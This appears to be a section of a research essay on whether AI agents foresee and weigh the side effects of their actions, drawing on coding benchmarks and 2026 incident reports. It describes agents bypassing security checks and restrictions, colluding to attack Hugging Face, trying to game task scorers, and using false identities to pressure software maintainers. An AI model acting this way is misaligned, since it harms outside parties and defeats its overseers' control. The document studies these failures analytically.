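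A coding agent that takes a shortcut may find the same program harder to extend later. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the specification grows, and the agent extends its own earlier solution and is free to structure the program however it likes. None of the 15 agents solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints.

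The benchmark also measures how the code gets worse over time. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source projects and 2.0 times as eroded, meaning that complexity was concentrated in a few places. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by smaller margins.

Telling agents to write good code reduced the initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third, but both then grew just as fast as before. Suppose a program starts with 90 redundant lines and gains 15 more at each checkpoint. If guidance lowers the starting number to 60, the program will reach 90 redundant lines two checkpoints later.

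The better start shows that the agents could recognise cleaner code and would write it when asked. The code still decayed at the same rate, which suggests that the agents didn't work out how each addition would affect the whole program, or that the guidance lost its influence as the code grew. The agents also couldn't foresee specifications they hadn't seen. Human developers can't either, but the comparison with them is loose because they were working on different projects.

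Untidy code doesn't necessarily cause problems later, and agents often passed a checkpoint while making their code worse. *SWE-CI* (2026) measures such problems more directly by defining maintainability as whether the code works correctly after later modifications. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) follows agents through 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each (574 steps in total), and every step after the first builds on code the agent has already written or changed. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), agents carry out a series of package upgrades, each starting from the code the previous one produced. *SWE-Chain* points out that SlopCodeBench's agents extend programs they wrote from scratch, which is different from maintaining a mature project written by people.

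If an agent's success rate falls over 15 steps, its early shortcuts may be the cause, or the later steps may just be harder. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving later agents the same task on two versions of the code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) takes this kind of approach, using a paired comparison of later agents' results to measure the technical debt left by an agent's change.

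The older benchmark SWE-bench presents one reported issue to fix and scores the fix immediately. If developers train agents in the same way, any problems that a shortcut causes later fall outside the episode. An agent trained like this could understand that a shortcut will cause trouble without having learned any reason to avoid it.

### Changes that nobody requested

SABENCH relies on a list of permitted changes for each task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that works without one. After checking whether an agent met its goal, the system searches the whole record again for material changes the user didn't request, such as an extra item in a shopping cart or enrolment in a service. It needs this second pass because nobody can list in advance every way a task might go wrong.

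The system scores the outcome and the agent's process separately. An unrequested side effect nearly always makes the outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only in proportion to its seriousness. If developers used these scores for training, the objective would penalize some side effects, but only those visible by the end of the run.

Some unrequested changes cause trouble much later. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looks for harmless requests that lead computer-using agents to do harm. The harms it lists include deleted files, altered network settings and messages sent to the wrong people. A user may not notice a missing file for months. Because the study was designed to find failures, its results can show that they are possible but not how common they are in ordinary use.

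The programmer Simon Willison (2026) passes on an example from a development team that asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. Afterwards, nothing in the product worked. The model had secured the insecure features by switching them off, and it knew they were off, because it had marked each one to be turned on again once the fixes were done. It seems to have accepted the temporary loss as part of the task, although the team would presumably have preferred a few more days of insecure features to a product that did nothing.

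### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes problems with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest. It had been told to post the results only to the company's Slack workspace, but the contest's rules called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that should have prevented a public submission, then submitted the results publicly.

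OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite the method, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, so closing the submission didn't undo the disclosure's effects. The contestants gained a useful idea and suffered no obvious harm, but OpenAI could no longer decide whether or when to publish it. The post doesn't report whether the model considered these effects. The conflict between the two sets of instructions is a simpler explanation for the disclosure than indifference to its consequences.

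Earlier models had given up on the public submission when they met the same restrictions. Persistence can cause side effects even if an agent's values and foresight stay the same. Suppose each attempt to get around a restriction has an independent 2% chance of working. An agent that stops after one attempt will nearly always fail, while one that makes 60 attempts has a 70% chance of succeeding.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security check blocked it, the model bypassed the check and wrote that it was doing so, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. It therefore broke the restriction knowingly, and gave it less weight than the task, if any.

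OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer, so some of the earlier misconduct may have come from forgetting what the user wanted. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because steps that each look harmless can add up to an unacceptable result.

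When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards missed only actions that it judged minor. In one of these, the model found many stuck processes and issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before it did anything. Checking what else was running would have shown how much the command could disrupt, but the post doesn't establish whether the model had considered this side effect.

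### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those later joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to private repositories and several private database records. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. The main model involved was an internal prototype not intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

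Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. They had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

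| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

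Around 60 of the agents acted mainly to get information about the scoring program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Many agents had concluded that their own task was impossible, and they aimed to make it look as if they had succeeded.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They didn't submit these answers because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, and most of the harm they later caused served a plan based on that belief. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone, by submitting the answers they had.

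The agents didn't harm Hugging Face out of ignorance, though. They often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One acknowledged this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% joined it.

A few agents did hold back. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers, citing ethical risks. A third asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering. So at least some of these agents gave some weight to outsiders' interests, though they usually ruled out particular steps rather than giving up the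 attack.

Some agents also made sacrifices for results that would arrive after their own runs had ended. They experimented on the scoring process and arranged for the findings to reach the message board after they had shut down. An agent could ruin its own task if the experiment failed, and only the agents still running could benefit if it worked. In the terms used for training experiments, these agents appeared to give weight to something beyond the episode.

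There are other explanations. Many of the volunteers had little to lose because they thought they could no longer get a good score. One with a very large budget left agreed to sacrifice its run after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". An agent that still expected to do well cancelled its experiment. It put the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20% and the chance that the experiment would help at less than 5%. Agents also pressed one another to keep their promises, and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases.

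Even so, these agents took more care over peers they couldn't see than over the company they were attacking. They also learned quickly from damage to themselves. When one agent's experiment seemed to have ended its run for good, the others became more cautious and within minutes warned against repeating it. By contrast, when Hugging Face locked the agents out, one guessed that heavy activity had overloaded the service and decided to wait for it to recover. It seems not to have considered that the company might have noticed the attack.

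The agents' written reasoning may not show what caused their behaviour, just as the deeper moves in the four-in-a-row traces had little effect on the moves models chose. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but it made errors, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and had taken part in the attack. The investigators had no time to check the labels in the table closely and couldn't query the main model. The claim that agents knew they were out of bounds is better supported than the exact ranking of their motives, because it appears repeatedly in the agents' own words.

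### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Between July 25 and 28, agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the count overstates how often agents independently went wrong.

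In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that several cases came close to causing it.

The agent paid close attention to some consequences of its actions. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of its reasoning from the technical report, in which it planned to delay a supportive message from a second false identity so that the message would look independent, which required predicting how people would react. But it had apparently chosen the project because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to the challenge. Like the agents at OpenAI, it could plan several steps ahead from a false premise.

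It is harder to judge how much weight the agent gave to the maintainers. AISI can't tell when the agent understood that they were real people, or how far it thought they were part of a fictional test. If it thought they were fictional, it was mistaken about the facts and might have treated people it knew to be real better. Telling an agent that the internet is real would help only if it cared about the people there. Otherwise, it would need a different remedy.

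The test conditions also made misbehavior more likely. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, allowed open internet access and never told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

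One agent's actions had a delayed effect on later runs. The agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Because the runs were no longer independent, 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would act this way. The figure is still more informative than most incident reports, which describe what went wrong but omit how many similar runs went well.

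### Asking for a prediction first

A controlled test could separate foresight from concern better than any of these incidents. Researchers would ask a model to predict an action's effects, then give the same model a task and see whether it avoids the harmful effects. Fable 5's remark about price-fixing was an accidental version of this test, but there was no comparison group, and it is uncertain whether the model thought the customers mattered.

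Suppose researchers prepare 100 irrigation jobs in which the easiest plan dries up a neighbour's well months later. They first ask a separate copy of the model what each plan will do, and it predicts the dry well in 80 jobs. Working normally, the agent avoids the damage in 30 jobs. When the researchers have it list the likely consequences before choosing a plan, it avoids the damage in 65.

If every job in which the agent avoids the damage is among the 80 it can predict, the 70 failures in normal working divide as follows:

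| Explanation | Jobs |
|---|---|
| The model can't foresee the dry well | 20 |
| It can, but doesn't work it out unless asked | 35 |
| It works it out and goes ahead anyway | 15 |

The request for a list of consequences has to be neutral. Asking only about the neighbour's well would suggest that the user wants to protect it, and the agent might then comply without caring about the well. Researchers could ask for all the consequences, including trivial ones, or include the copy's forecast among other facts about the farm. They would also need to check whether the agent recognises that it is being tested.

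The 15 remaining jobs still include cases of both indifference and reluctant acceptance. Varying how difficult a safer plan is would help separate them. If the agent protects the well when that takes one extra step but not when it takes twenty, it gives the well some weight and accepted the loss in the second case for the sake of the task. If it drains the well even when the safer plan is equally easy, it probably gives the well no weight.

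The same design can measure discounting from behaviour instead of survey answers. Researchers would keep the damage the same, vary when it arrives, from tomorrow to next season to ten years from now, and record how many extra steps the agent takes to prevent it at each delay. An agent that takes 20 extra steps to prevent the loss of the well tomorrow but only 5 to prevent it next season gives the later loss about a quarter of the weight of the earlier one, provided that it is equally sure of both forecasts and minds each extra step equally.
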